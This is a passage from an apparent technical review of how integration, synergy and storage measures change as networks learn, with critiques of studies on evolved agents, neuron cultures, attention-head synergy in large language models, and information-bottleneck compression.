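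The first two block tasks don't require a Φ above zero, because agents with a Φ of zero solved them perfectly. Task 4 seems more likely to require integration, since all eight lineages that scored above 90% were integrated. However, Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a network with four hidden units and a Φ of zero might still solve Task 4, and that any task could be solved without integration given enough units and time steps.

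If a noiseless agent starts every block in the same state, its behaviour depends only on what its two sensors have detected since the block appeared. Each block falls for 36 steps, so two chains of 35 units, in which each unit copies the one before it, would hold all the earlier readings. If the motors could read both chains and the current sensors, they could reproduce the behaviour of any such agent, including the best one, with 70 extra units and no feedback. Gates with only a few inputs would need further layers to combine the readings, so the agent would react a few steps late.

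A minimum might therefore exist for a given task, level of performance and number of units. One might also exist for tasks without a time limit, like the tollbooth that opens after every six coins, which needs a loop no matter how many on-off units it has. But the minimum that the maze experiments suggest doesn't apply to a larger network, because it has enough units to store its past in a chain instead of a loop.

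### Agents that learn during their lives

Evolved agents of this kind don't learn, because their networks stay fixed from birth. Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019), in *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, evolved agents whose networks could also change during their lives. Each agent had to follow arrows across a grid to a goal, but the effects of its four actions differed between versions of the environment. Action A might turn it left in one version and move it forward in another. The agent had 512 steps in each of the 24 versions to learn by trial and error what its actions did. The agents received no feedback on which actions had worked, so they also had to evolve a way of generating their own.

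After 200,000 generations, only 13 of the 200 runs had produced agents that reached the goal at least twice as often with learning as without it. In these 13 runs, integration fell on average over the course of evolution, and it also fell as the agents learned during their lives. Over the same period, the mutual information between the inputs and outputs of their logic gates rose, so the individual gates became more informative.

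The paper's abstract states that systems which improve through learning increase their ability to integrate information, but the results and conclusions both describe a decrease. The results are more reliable than the abstract. The decrease during an agent's lifetime became smaller as the agents evolved to learn better.

Sheneman and colleagues point out that random agents can have high integration regardless of how well they perform. They argue that good performance requires only a minimum amount of integration, so evolution can start with high integration and reduce it without hurting performance. Their plot of integration against performance marks this minimum with a line, but they drew the line by hand. The measure is again stochastic interaction, this time with every unit treated as a separate part, so reflexes raise it here too.

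The lifetime measurements are based on what the network would do from every possible state, with all states equally likely. The units therefore start out independent, so total correlation is zero and the score is the same as whole-minus-sum. The calculation doesn't depend on which states the agents visited, so the fall during learning reflects a change in the network itself.

### Networks that train by correcting errors

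Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which corrects errors gradually. In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Martinez Mediano and Shanahan (2017) tracked the information that individual neurons carried about a target during training. They found a short first phase in which the neurons learned redundant information, then a second in which each neuron specialised and learned information unique to it. The second phase resembles the change from the identical pair to the separate pair.

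Research on networks that recognise handwritten digits has found a similar trend. According to the Bernstein Network's *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), David Ehrlich and colleagues used partial information decomposition to calculate how many neurons one has to read to obtain a layer's information. The number fell during training and was lower in layers closer to the output. This plausibly means that less of the information was synergistic.

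*Task Optimization Drives Statistical Decorrelation*, a small 2026 preprint, trained feed-forward and recurrent networks on tasks such as exclusive-or. Total correlation among the units fell as accuracy rose in both kinds of network, though it was higher throughout in the recurrent ones.

The preprint's estimate of total correlation assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, so it detects only linear correlations and misses dependence such as exclusive-or. Two independent coin flips and a third unit that computes their exclusive-or have a total correlation of 1 bit, because their separate entropies add up to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits. But no two of the three are correlated, so the Gaussian estimate is 0. A fall in this estimate could mean that the units became more independent, or that they came to depend on each other in a way the estimate misses.

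Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, set every unit in one layer to random values instead of using recorded activity. They then measured the mutual information between that layer and the next, which they call effective information. They repeated this throughout training for two very small feed-forward networks. One classified iris flowers from four measurements, and the other recognised the digits 0 to 4 in 5-by-5-pixel images. They trained each network three times from different random weights.

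Effective information changed most while the error was falling fastest. It hardly changed later, when the networks were overfitting, or improving only on their training examples. In many layers it rose and then fell. One possible reason is that weights keep growing during training. When a connection's weight is near zero, the receiving unit barely responds to the sending unit. A larger weight transmits more, up to a peak at about 2.7 for the common S-shaped activation function. Beyond that, the receiving unit is nearly always fully on or fully off, so the connection transmits less detail.

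Marrow and colleagues also defined a measure of integration for feed-forward layers, where φ is always zero. It is the effective information between two whole layers minus the sum of the information between each unit in one layer and each unit in the other. Like whole-minus-sum, this score can be negative when units carry redundant information. It ended higher in the digit networks than in the flower networks, which Marrow and colleagues attribute to the digit task being more complex.

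A digit network with five hidden layers, more than the task needed, became as accurate as the smaller networks, yet effective information and its two components barely changed in any of the five layers during training. A researcher who looked only at these measures would have seen little sign that the network had learned.

### Storage during training

There is less evidence about storage. Albantakis and colleagues measured the mutual information between the state of an agent's whole network at one step and its state at the next, which is a collective measure of storage. This mutual information increased during evolution in all four tasks and was highest in Task 4, which required the most memory. The information passing directly from sensors to motors peaked early in Tasks 1 and 2, then fell as the agents' memory improved.

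However, this collective measure doesn't correct for input. A falling block drifts steadily in one direction, so successive sensor readings are similar. An agent that learned to keep a block in view could raise the score by making its input more predictable, without storing more information.

*Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos* (Matzner, 2017) began by repeating the reservoir experiments on random networks. As before, active information storage peaked at the edge of chaos, and errors on the NARMA-30 task were lowest just before the peak.

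Matzner then evolved the internal connections of such networks, using five runs of 2,000 generations. The best evolved network was about as good at NARMA-30 as the best random one, and its error in recalling past inputs was 0.009, compared with 0.26. It had 383 connections, while the random network had more than 23,000. Its Lyapunov exponent was −0.27, well inside the stable range and away from the point where storage peaks in random networks. Matzner didn't measure storage in the evolved networks, and we can't assume it was low, because their wiring is so different from that of random networks. Still, selection for good memory need not push a network towards the edge of chaos, even though random networks store the most there.

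### Learning in living neurons

Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, studied learning in cultures of living neurons. They separated the cells, let them grow new connections on an array of electrodes, and stimulated them through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden on-off sources determined the probability of a pulse at each electrode. Across 27 experiments on 12 cultures, each with 100 sessions of 256 trials, the neurons' responses came to distinguish the sources.

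The researchers estimated integration by measuring synergy between pairs of electrodes, then finding the groups that were hardest to divide. Integration rose in the early sessions, then fell or levelled off, and ended slightly above its starting value. What they call accuracy, which is how well the inferred states of the sources explain the pulses, kept improving. It doesn't measure how often the culture gave a right answer, because the culture had no task.

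Integration was only weakly related to accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.38, but its correlation with Bayesian surprise was 0.89. Bayesian surprise measures how far each stimulus shifts the network's inferred beliefs, so this suggests that integration is highest while those beliefs are changing, rather than when the network has learned. But variability in the neurons' responses might explain part of the correlation with surprise. Bayesian surprise was higher in sessions with more varied responses, and electrodes with more varied responses tended to belong to the more integrated groups.

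A rise followed by a fall could explain why some of the other results conflict. A study that stopped early would find only the rise in integration, and one that started late would find only the fall. But the cultures differ from artificial networks in so many ways that the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Why the directions differ

Differences between measures can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the same measure, stochastic interaction, rose in the maze experiments and fell in the agents that learned. The network's starting state also matters. Albantakis and colleagues began with agents whose units had no connections, so Φ was zero and could only rise. Gradient descent usually starts from a network with random weights between all the units of neighbouring layers. Those units already respond to the same inputs, so there is substantial correlation between them that training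 can reduce.

The number of units also affects whether storage and integration rise or fall. An agent with only four hidden units has to use each one for several purposes, and loops are an efficient way to do this. A larger network can use different units for different purposes. Language models, covered in the next section, are larger still and might not follow either pattern.

The maze and falling-block tasks reveal information a little at a time, so an agent that can't remember does badly. A network that recognises digits receives the whole image at once and can classify it in a single pass, without memory of earlier inputs.

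Gradient descent should also generally reduce redundancy, because if two noiseless units carry the same information, the second adds nothing, and the network can usually reduce its error more by using that unit for something else. Redundant copies are useful when units are noisy. If each unit encodes a bit correctly 90% of the time, the majority of three units with independent errors is correct 97% of the time. We should therefore expect noisy networks, including brains, to keep more redundancy than the noiseless networks used in most training experiments.

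### Training against shared information

All these studies tracked a measure as performance improved, which can't show whether performance depended on it. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, came closer to testing this by training recurrent networks with a penalty on the mutual information between two halves of their units. For two parts, mutual information equals total correlation.

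The network had to remember two independent bits. Brief pulses on four input lines switched each bit on or off, and two outputs had to show the current values until the next pulse. A second network estimated the mutual information between the main network's two halves by comparing real pairs of their states with shuffled pairs. The researchers added this estimate to the main network's error, so training reduced both the error and the estimate. A run counted as a success if the outputs were correct more than 90% of the time.

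All 40 runs succeeded, 20 with the penalty and 20 without it, but the networks differed internally. With the penalty, each half of the network tended to specialise in one of the two bits. An index of this specialisation, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. The index also varied widely between the penalised runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

For this task, competence didn't depend on how much information the halves shared. The test was lenient, because every network passed the 90% threshold, which could obscure small differences in performance. The task also divides into two independent parts, and the penalty might have reduced performance more in a network that had to combine the bits.

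Even then, the halves could have low mutual information and still depend on each other. Suppose one half stored the second bit and the other stored whether the two bits matched. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be on or off, the mutual information between the halves is zero. Yet recovering the first bit would require reading both halves, and whenever a pulse changed that bit, the half that stored the match would need the second bit's value to update correctly.

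## What have integration measures found in large language models?

Nobody can compute φ for a whole language model, so researchers have to simplify the model first. One study reduced the activations in a layer to four on-off units, applied integrated information theory to them, and found no significant sign of what it tested for. Another compared pairs of attention heads and found a pattern that appears during training and seems to matter for performance. The studies used different units and made different comparisons, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

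### Reducing a layer to four units

*Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025) used published results from theory-of-mind tests, which check whether a person can work out what others believe or intend. Volunteers had answered questions about hints, false beliefs, irony and short stories, and each answer had a score. Li fed the questions and the volunteers' answers to four open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) instead of having the models answer the questions themselves.

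Li then turned the activations in each layer into a small network:

1. *Combine the question with the answer.* For each token in the answer, Li averaged the layer's vectors for all the tokens in the question, giving more weight to those that matched the answer token's vector.
2. *Join answers together.* One answer is too short to analyse, so Li strung together answers that had received the same score on the same question. Where there were too few, other language models wrote extra versions of the human answers.
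3. *Keep four dimensions.* Each vector had 4,096 or 8,192 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and Li kept the top four. Each became a unit that is on when its value is above its own average.
4. *Count transitions.* Four on-off units have 16 possible states. Li treated each token as a time step and counted how often each state followed each other state.
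5. *Calculate Φ.* Li computed Φ (not φ) under versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the theory and averaged it over the states that occurred.

These steps lose a great deal of information, leaving at most 4 bits in the state at each token. Each unit mixes all the layer's dimensions, so it doesn't correspond to any part of the model. The averaging in step 1 happens outside the model, so the sequence Li measured is partly a product of the analysis.

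The formulas for Φ assume that the next state depends only on the present one, which is doubtful for a layer measured without the key-value cache. Li dealt with this by trying many random combinations of answers, from about 50 to 1,000 tokens long, and discarding any that significantly violated the assumption. But short sequences rarely show a significant violation, because they contain so little data. In 50 tokens, the network visits each of its 16 states only about three times on average, which is too few to estimate which state usually comes next.

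### Good answers and poor answers

Li didn't treat a positive Φ as meaningful by itself. The prediction was that better answers would have a higher Φ, because brain studies link better performance on these tests to stronger coordination between brain regions. To count as a possible sign of consciousness, a result had to meet three criteria:

- Φ was higher for the better answers on more than 80% of the questions in a task.
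- The difference between the scores was statistically significant.
- The theory's measures predicted the scores better than a *span representation*, a simple summary of the same four-dimensional sequence that has nothing to do with consciousness.

The span representation consists of the vectors for the first and last tokens, their product and their difference, 16 numbers in total. Li judged the predictions by the probability that a classifier would rank a random good answer above a random poor one.

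In the final layers, no combination of model and task met the first criterion. The span representation predicted the scores better than the theory's measures in every case but one, and the exception wasn't significant. Φ was at a disadvantage because it is a single number, while the span representation has 16. But Li also tested 16-number versions of the theory's measures, and the span representation usually outperformed those too.

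Li then repeated the analysis for 13 layers of each model. Four results met the first two criteria, all in later layers of the smaller Llama model, but none met the third. With four models, four tasks, 13 layers and two versions of the theory, there were up to 416 combinations, so a few such results are unsurprising. The irony and hints tasks also had very few usable questions (12 and 13, respectively).

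The only results to meet all three criteria came from Mixtral's final layer on the short stories, in a control in which Li shuffled the order of the vectors' dimensions. Li calls them a tentative indication of consciousness, which seems too generous. Principal component analysis doesn't depend on the order of the dimensions, so shuffling every vector the same way should leave Φ unchanged, and any difference would come from which answers the search happened to select. If Li instead shuffled each answer differently, the same dimension would mean different things in different answers. Mixtral also lost the most data, because the software often couldn't build a valid network from its transitions.

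I would put little weight on the null result either. The brain studies concern people working out an answer, whereas Li's models were processing answers that somebody else had written. A model might need as much integration to process a poor answer as a good one. The result shows that one heavily reduced measure didn't reliably separate good human answers from poor ones. It doesn't show a competent model scoring no better than a control, because the models had no task to perform.

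### Attention heads in pairs

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, kept the model's own components as units. They gave several models about 60 prompts, ranging from correcting a sentence's grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the magnitude of each attention head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head and prompt.

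They then applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads and used two of its 16 atoms. *Persistent synergy* is information available only from the two heads together, and still only from both at the next token. *Persistent redundancy* is information that each head carries separately at both tokens. They averaged each quantity over all the pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

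In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units measured were experts, alternative feed-forward networks of which only some are used for each token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core, after a similar pattern in the human brain, where redundancy dominates in the sensory and motor areas.

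To find out whether training produces the core, they examined copies of the language model Pythia-1B saved at different stages of training. The ranks looked random in the earliest copies, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually. This is good evidence that the transformer design alone doesn't produce the pattern.

The Pythia result shows that synergy and redundancy became arranged differently across layers during training, but not whether integration rose or fell. Ranks show only how heads compare with each other, and the researchers also rescaled the layers' ranks to run from 0 to 1. If training had removed 90% of every head's synergy, the ranking would be the same. A head can also rank highly because its redundancy is unusually low, even if its synergy is only average.

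### What the recordings leave out

A head's output is a vector with many dimensions, but the analysis uses only its size and ignores its direction. Suppose a head marks singular subjects with one vector and plural subjects with the opposite vector of the same size. The size never changes, so its entropy is zero and the analysis detects none of the grammatical information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using size is a simplification.

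Their analysis also looks for relationships between one token and the next, and treats the outputs of all the layers as simultaneous. It therefore skips most of the computation, which passes from layer to layer while the model processes a single token. It measures how patterns of head activity persist from token to token, which partly reflects the text itself. Two heads that both respond to punctuation will be statistically related even if neither affects the other.

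Comparing heads in pairs misses any synergy that requires three or more heads, so Riedl and Rosas describe the result as the density of synergy between pairs. The attention-head analyses leave out the feed-forward networks, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters, and the analysis of DeepSeek's experts leaves out the attention heads.

### Synergy between heads that don't interact

A more serious problem concerns the rule for redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the original 2010 formula,

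redundancy = Σ p(y) min{ I(Y=y ; X₁), I(Y=y ; X₂) },

which takes the smaller contribution separately for each value y of the target and then averages. Riedl and Rosas write that the same study used minimum mutual information, the rule that averages first and then takes the smaller total. Fernando Rosas is an author of both papers.

The two formulas can give very different values for synergy. Suppose a target has three equally likely values. One source reveals whether the target has the first value, and another reveals whether it has the second. The 2010 formula gives 0.33 bits of synergy, and minimum mutual information gives 0.67 bits.

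The 2010 formula covers a single target, so a decomposition over time needs an extended version. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the extension based on minimum mutual information, in which redundancy is the smallest mutual information between any earlier source and any later one. Riedl and Rosas may therefore be describing the calculation the team actually ran.

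If so, the ranking has a flaw that neither paper discusses. The minimum rule assigns synergy even to the separate pair from earlier, whose units never interact, and the decomposition over time makes this worse. When all 16 atoms are calculated, the pair has 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. The atoms still add up to the 2 bits that the pair retains, because four of the others are −1. More generally, if two independent units store different amounts of information, their persistent synergy is twice the smaller amount.

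A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic because the size of its output persists from token to token, independently of other heads. This persistence is closer to active information storage than to integration. Researchers could test for this by pairing each head's recording with recordings of other heads from different prompts, which would preserve how each head changes over time but remove any interaction between them. If the middle layers still ranked highest, their ranking wouldn't be evidence that heads combine information.

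Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare trained models with untrained ones but don't report this kind of control. Riedl and Rosas say that rankings based on pairs need to be compared with data in which the effect is absent. They also recommend first running the analysis on simple systems with known answers, including one in which each source has only unique information.

### Damaging and retraining the core

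Whatever the synergy ranking measures, it identifies heads that affect the model's output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads (or experts, in DeepSeek) one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order. They ran the altered model on responses the intact model had written and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's. In all four models tested, removing the most synergistic units first changed these probabilities more than removing units in random order.

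In a second experiment, they added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they disrupted the 25% of heads with the highest synergy ranks, less with random heads, and least with the most redundant ones.

These experiments don't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of a head's position in the model. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so disrupting them mostly affects those layers, while random disruption affects every layer a little. Concentration alone can't explain the results, because the redundant heads are concentrated at the two ends of the model, and disrupting them did the least harm. But the middle layers might be important for reasons unrelated to synergy. A better control would disrupt heads with low synergy ranks in the same layers.

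Other researchers have found that removing some of a model's middle layers doesn't reduce its performance much. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that don't require much integration. This is plausible. They could test it by comparing the damage on easy and hard prompts, but they don't report that comparison.

They also tried to improve a model by training only some of its heads. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, they trained the more synergistic half of the heads, the more redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it generates. Training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5.0).

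Those figures compare the difference in average accuracy with the variation between runs, so a large value can reflect either a big improvement or very consistent runs. For each run, the researchers reported the best of six saved versions, chosen by accuracy on the same benchmark. This inflates the reported accuracy of all three groups, though there is no obvious reason it would favour the synergistic one.

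With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that this is because supervised training encourages memorisation, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which depends on synergy. But the two kinds of training used different datasets, and the reinforcement-learning test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The result shows that the choice of heads matters for reinforcement learning on this model, but it is weaker evidence that synergy helps a model generalise.

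### Does removing a head test synergy?

Riedl and Rosas call the core causally necessary for abilities that demand integration. This claims more than the experiments show, because removing a head removes everything it does, including anything it does alone. But in their own guidelines, they warn that synergy in recordings isn't the same as synergy under intervention, and advise researchers who want to make causal claims to vary something that changes the synergy.

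Researchers can test for interaction more directly by removing two components separately and then together. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) does this with attention heads and selected parts of the feed-forward networks in language models trained for medicine. It defines synergy as the effect of removing both minus the sum of the separate effects. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum, which the paper interprets as redundancy. The interactions in the other models were too small to interpret without replication.

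Synergy measured this way can have the opposite sign from information-theoretic synergy. Suppose two units hold copies of the same bit and later layers can read either copy. Removing one unit loses nothing and removing both loses 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1, which counts as synergy even though the units are redundant. If the output is instead the exclusive-or of two units that hold independent coin flips, removing either unit loses the whole bit, and so does removing both. The score is then 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as redundancy even though all the information is synergistic. The AlphaMed result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the synergistic core.

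### Why the two studies differ

| | Li | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | human answers, plus model-written versions | the model's own responses |
| Units | four mixtures of a layer's dimensions | attention heads or experts |
| Value of a unit | on or off | size of its output |
| Measure | Φ of all four units | synergy and redundancy in pairs |
| Main comparison | good and poor answers | different layers |
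| Trained compared with untrained | no | yes |
| Interventions on the model | none | removal, noise and retraining |

Both results could hold for the same model. Li kept the layer fixed and varied the quality of the text, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the same prompts throughout and compared layers. A model could have much more synergy in its middle layers than elsewhere and still have the same amount for good and poor answers.

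The measures also give different results for systems as simple as the separate pair, which has a Φ of zero but 2 bits of persistent synergy under the minimum rule. So the two studies might have ranked the layers differently even if Li had compared them in the same way.

Running each method on the other's comparison would help explain the difference. If Li's method gave the same Φ for trained and untrained models, it would probably be too insensitive to detect much of what training does. For the reverse test, Riedl and Rosas predict that text that requires more reasoning about other people's beliefs will raise synergy in the core but not in the outer layers. They propose to measure this with the synergy-redundancy rank. But heads in the core already rank near the top, and one head can move up only if another moves down, so the test would need to measure amounts of synergy rather than ranks.

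Riedl and Rosas's discussion isn't an independent check on the original study because it shares an author with that study. Independent researchers could start by repeating the ranking with a second redundancy rule and with recordings mixed between prompts, neither of which requires training a model.

### Rewarding a model for integration

Training a language model to have more integration might improve its answers if integration contributes to its reasoning. Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) tried this with two rewards in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*. They used Li's method of turning a sequence of tokens into a few on-off units, but applied it to text that the model generated during training.

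The first reward used Φ itself, which was so slow to calculate that the network had to be limited to three units. Five versions of the experiment trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, and accuracy stayed about the same. Most versions shortened the model's answers, but the baseline shortened them more.

The second reward used only intrinsic information, step 2 of the calculation of φ described earlier. Intrinsic information is high when each state reliably leads to one particular next state and follows from one particular previous state. The reward omitted the later steps, which test cuts, so it didn't measure integration.

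Akbari and colleagues combined this reward with one for correct answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500 (mathematics problems), Countdown (number puzzles) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Each cell in the table gives accuracy, followed by the average answer length in tokens.

| Training | MATH-500 | Countdown | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
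| None beyond the original model | 89%, 2,831 | 30%, 1,189 | 17%, 5,753 |
| Correct answers only | 90%, 2,930 | 37%, 2,283 | 40%, 5,172 |
| With intrinsic information, 4 units | 89%, 2,248 | 35%, 1,078 | 23%, 3,988 |
| With intrinsic information, 5 units | 89%, 2,059 | 30%, 1,068 | 23%, 4,846 |

The paper emphasises that answers became up to 31% shorter than the original model's without a loss of accuracy. But compared with the model rewarded only for correct answers, accuracy on GPQA fell from 40% to 23%, which is about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. On MATH-500, answers were 23% to 30% shorter than the same model's, and accuracy was only one point lower.

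Akbari and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to stronger cause-and-effect relationships in the text. Their method of estimating the reward could also favour short answers. A state that occurs only once has one recorded successor, so that successor's estimated probability is 1 and the state looks perfectly predictable. Such states are more common in shorter answers and in networks with more units. In the main experiment, they pooled several answers to the same prompt, which reduces this bias but may not remove it. They could test for remaining bias by cutting long answers short and checking whether the reward rises.

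Both rewards depended on a few units that the researchers derived from the generated text, so neither acted directly on how the model's components work together. An experiment that did so could follow Tomoda and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks with a penalty on information shared between two halves of the network itself. Rewarding synergy between attention heads in a similar way would test whether integration improves a language model's answers, provided that the measure didn't also reward heads for storing information separately.

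## Can the measures tell computing an answer from looking it up?

Block's machine, which passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in a stored table, is too big to build for any open-ended task. A 50,000-token vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish that a table could leave out, but even if every token had only ten sensible successors, about 10²⁰ prompts would remain. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can store about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it couldn't hold even a one-bit answer for one prompt in a million. It could store more answers only by exploiting regularities among them, and then it would no longer be a pure lookup table.

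A model could still look up some answers and compute others. It might work out the sum of two unfamiliar numbers but recall the answer to 12 × 12. Some answers have to be looked up, since the capital of France can't be calculated from the word "France". In most experiments on small networks, the network could easily store a table covering every possible input.

Most procedures also contain tables. People who do long addition rely on memorised sums of single digits. A unit that keeps a running parity needs a table with four rows, one for each combination of its state and the next bit. Unlike Block's machine, the unit reuses its rows for a sequence of any length. A measure would have to detect this kind of reuse to be useful for the procedural sense of processing.

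### Five bits

In a short research sprint, a team of three looked for such a difference in very small networks. They trained 20 networks to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence, and 20 more to return a bit assigned at random to each sequence. The random task has no rule to find, so they expected the second group to learn something like a lookup table. They also expected the networks in that group to resemble each other more than those in the first group would, because there should be many ways to copy a bit but only one way to memorise a list.

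They compared layers by dividing the mutual information between two layers by their joint entropy, which gives 1 if each layer's state determines the other's. The networks with random labels seemed to keep more information about the input, but the plots were messy and the team drew no firm conclusion. They blamed their design, which used shared information between layers as a proxy for similarity of method and the choice of tasks as a proxy for the theory they wanted to test, so a failure could have come from either proxy. Their overall similarity score wasn't even highest when they compared a network with itself.

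Apart from the difference between a rule and a table, the two tasks also differ in how many input bits they depend on. Returning the first bit requires only that bit, while the random labels depend on all five. Parity would have been a better comparison because it is a simple rule that also depends on every bit.

Better tasks would not have solved the whole problem. Suppose we list all 32 sequences next to their first bits, then shuffle the sequences and leave the labels in place. This replaces the rule with a random table, but the whole input still shares exactly 1 bit with the label, because mutual information depends on how often states occur together, not on what the states are. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, acknowledge that for deterministic functions, mutual information alone can't distinguish a simple rule from an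 essentially random one.

Synergy does change under the shuffle, because it depends on the separate bits of the input. But high synergy between input bits fits a random table about as well as it fits parity, so it doesn't show whether a network computes an answer or looks it up. When the label is the first bit, that bit carries all the information about the label and there is no synergy. When the label is the parity of all five bits, no smaller group of bits carries any information about it. In a random table, a single input bit shares only about 0.02 bits with the label on average, so nearly all the information is in combinations of bits.

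*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that synergistic functions generalise better, partly because they are less sensitive to input noise. Parity fits this argument poorly, because it is entirely synergistic in the sense used here, yet flipping any single bit changes its output.

### Does learning discard information?

Another approach is to examine what information a network discards. A lookup table has a separate entry for each input, so a layer that feeds one must retain enough information to tell the inputs apart. If a layer gives the same representation to all the inputs that need the same treatment, later layers can't be looking up individual inputs.

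Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks do discard information in this way. They trained small feed-forward networks on patterns of 12 on-off inputs. There are 4,096 possible patterns, so identifying one takes 12 bits. The correct output depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so at most 6 of those bits were relevant. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's range of activation into 30 bins and treated all values in a bin as the same.

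The layers gained information about the correct output in the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches of examples. They believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also removed much of the information about the correct output.

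Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), then changed the activation function. The original networks used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. With ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the layers' estimated information about the input only rose.

They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight. When the weight is very large, a tanh unit's output is nearly always close to −1 or 1, as in the networks of Marrow and colleagues, so it occupies only two bins and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows.

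Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they trained on all the examples at once, so random batches weren't the cause. Compression and generalisation each occurred without the other in some of their networks.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes a more basic problem with the estimates. If a network adds no noise and its activation function never becomes completely flat, two different inputs almost always produce different activations, though the difference can be minute. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, every layer therefore carries exactly 12 bits about the input. If the inputs vary continuously, the amount is infinite. In both cases, the amount cannot fall as the network learns.

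The published curves rose and fell because of the bins. Two activation patterns count as identical if they fall in the same bins, and with narrow enough bins the curve becomes a flat line at 12 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the curves tracked clustering, in which a network gathers inputs with the same label close together. They confirmed this in networks with slight noise added to every unit, where the mutual information is finite and can actually change.

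Clustering is a real effect of training, but it isn't a reliable sign that a network has found a general rule. In one noisy tanh network, the error on new inputs began to grow while compression continued. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights so that few units saturated, compression nearly disappeared and accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. Memorisation should also produce clusters, at least near the output, because a network that has memorised its training examples must still give the same answer to all those with the same label.

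Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, so they could calculate mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but the hidden layers compressed only with some activation functions. Compression can therefore be genuine, but a network can learn without it in its hidden layers.

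### Compression in language models

The same problem affects language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost certainly produce different activations at the last token, before training and after any finite number of training steps. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and no rounding, but in billions of comparisons on six real models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activations. They could also reconstruct a prompt exactly from one layer's activations at all its tokens.

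The last token's activations therefore carry all the information in the prompt, regardless of training. An exact measurement would give the same value for a random model and a trained one. It also wouldn't show how a model reaches its answer, since a model can retain the whole prompt and still base its answer on a general rule.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, nevertheless report that OLMo2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, goes through a fitting phase and then a compression phase during training. They assign each activation vector partly to each of a set of random directions, with more weight on the directions closest to its own. Like binning, this blurs small differences between vectors. For most results they also measure information about single tokens instead of whole prompts. Their results can therefore be correct even though no information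 about the prompt is ever completely lost.

The ratio of a model's information about the text that follows to its information about the text so far correlated with scores on six benchmarks across six families of models. The blurred measure evidently reflects something relevant to performance. But a model can get a benchmark question right by recalling the answer or by working it out, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two.

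### Synergy during grokking

To check whether a measure can detect lookup, researchers need a network that they know has memorised its answers. Grokking comes close to providing one. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples while doing badly on other examples, and much later in training its accuracy on those other examples suddenly improves. Researchers can therefore compare the same network before and after it generalises.

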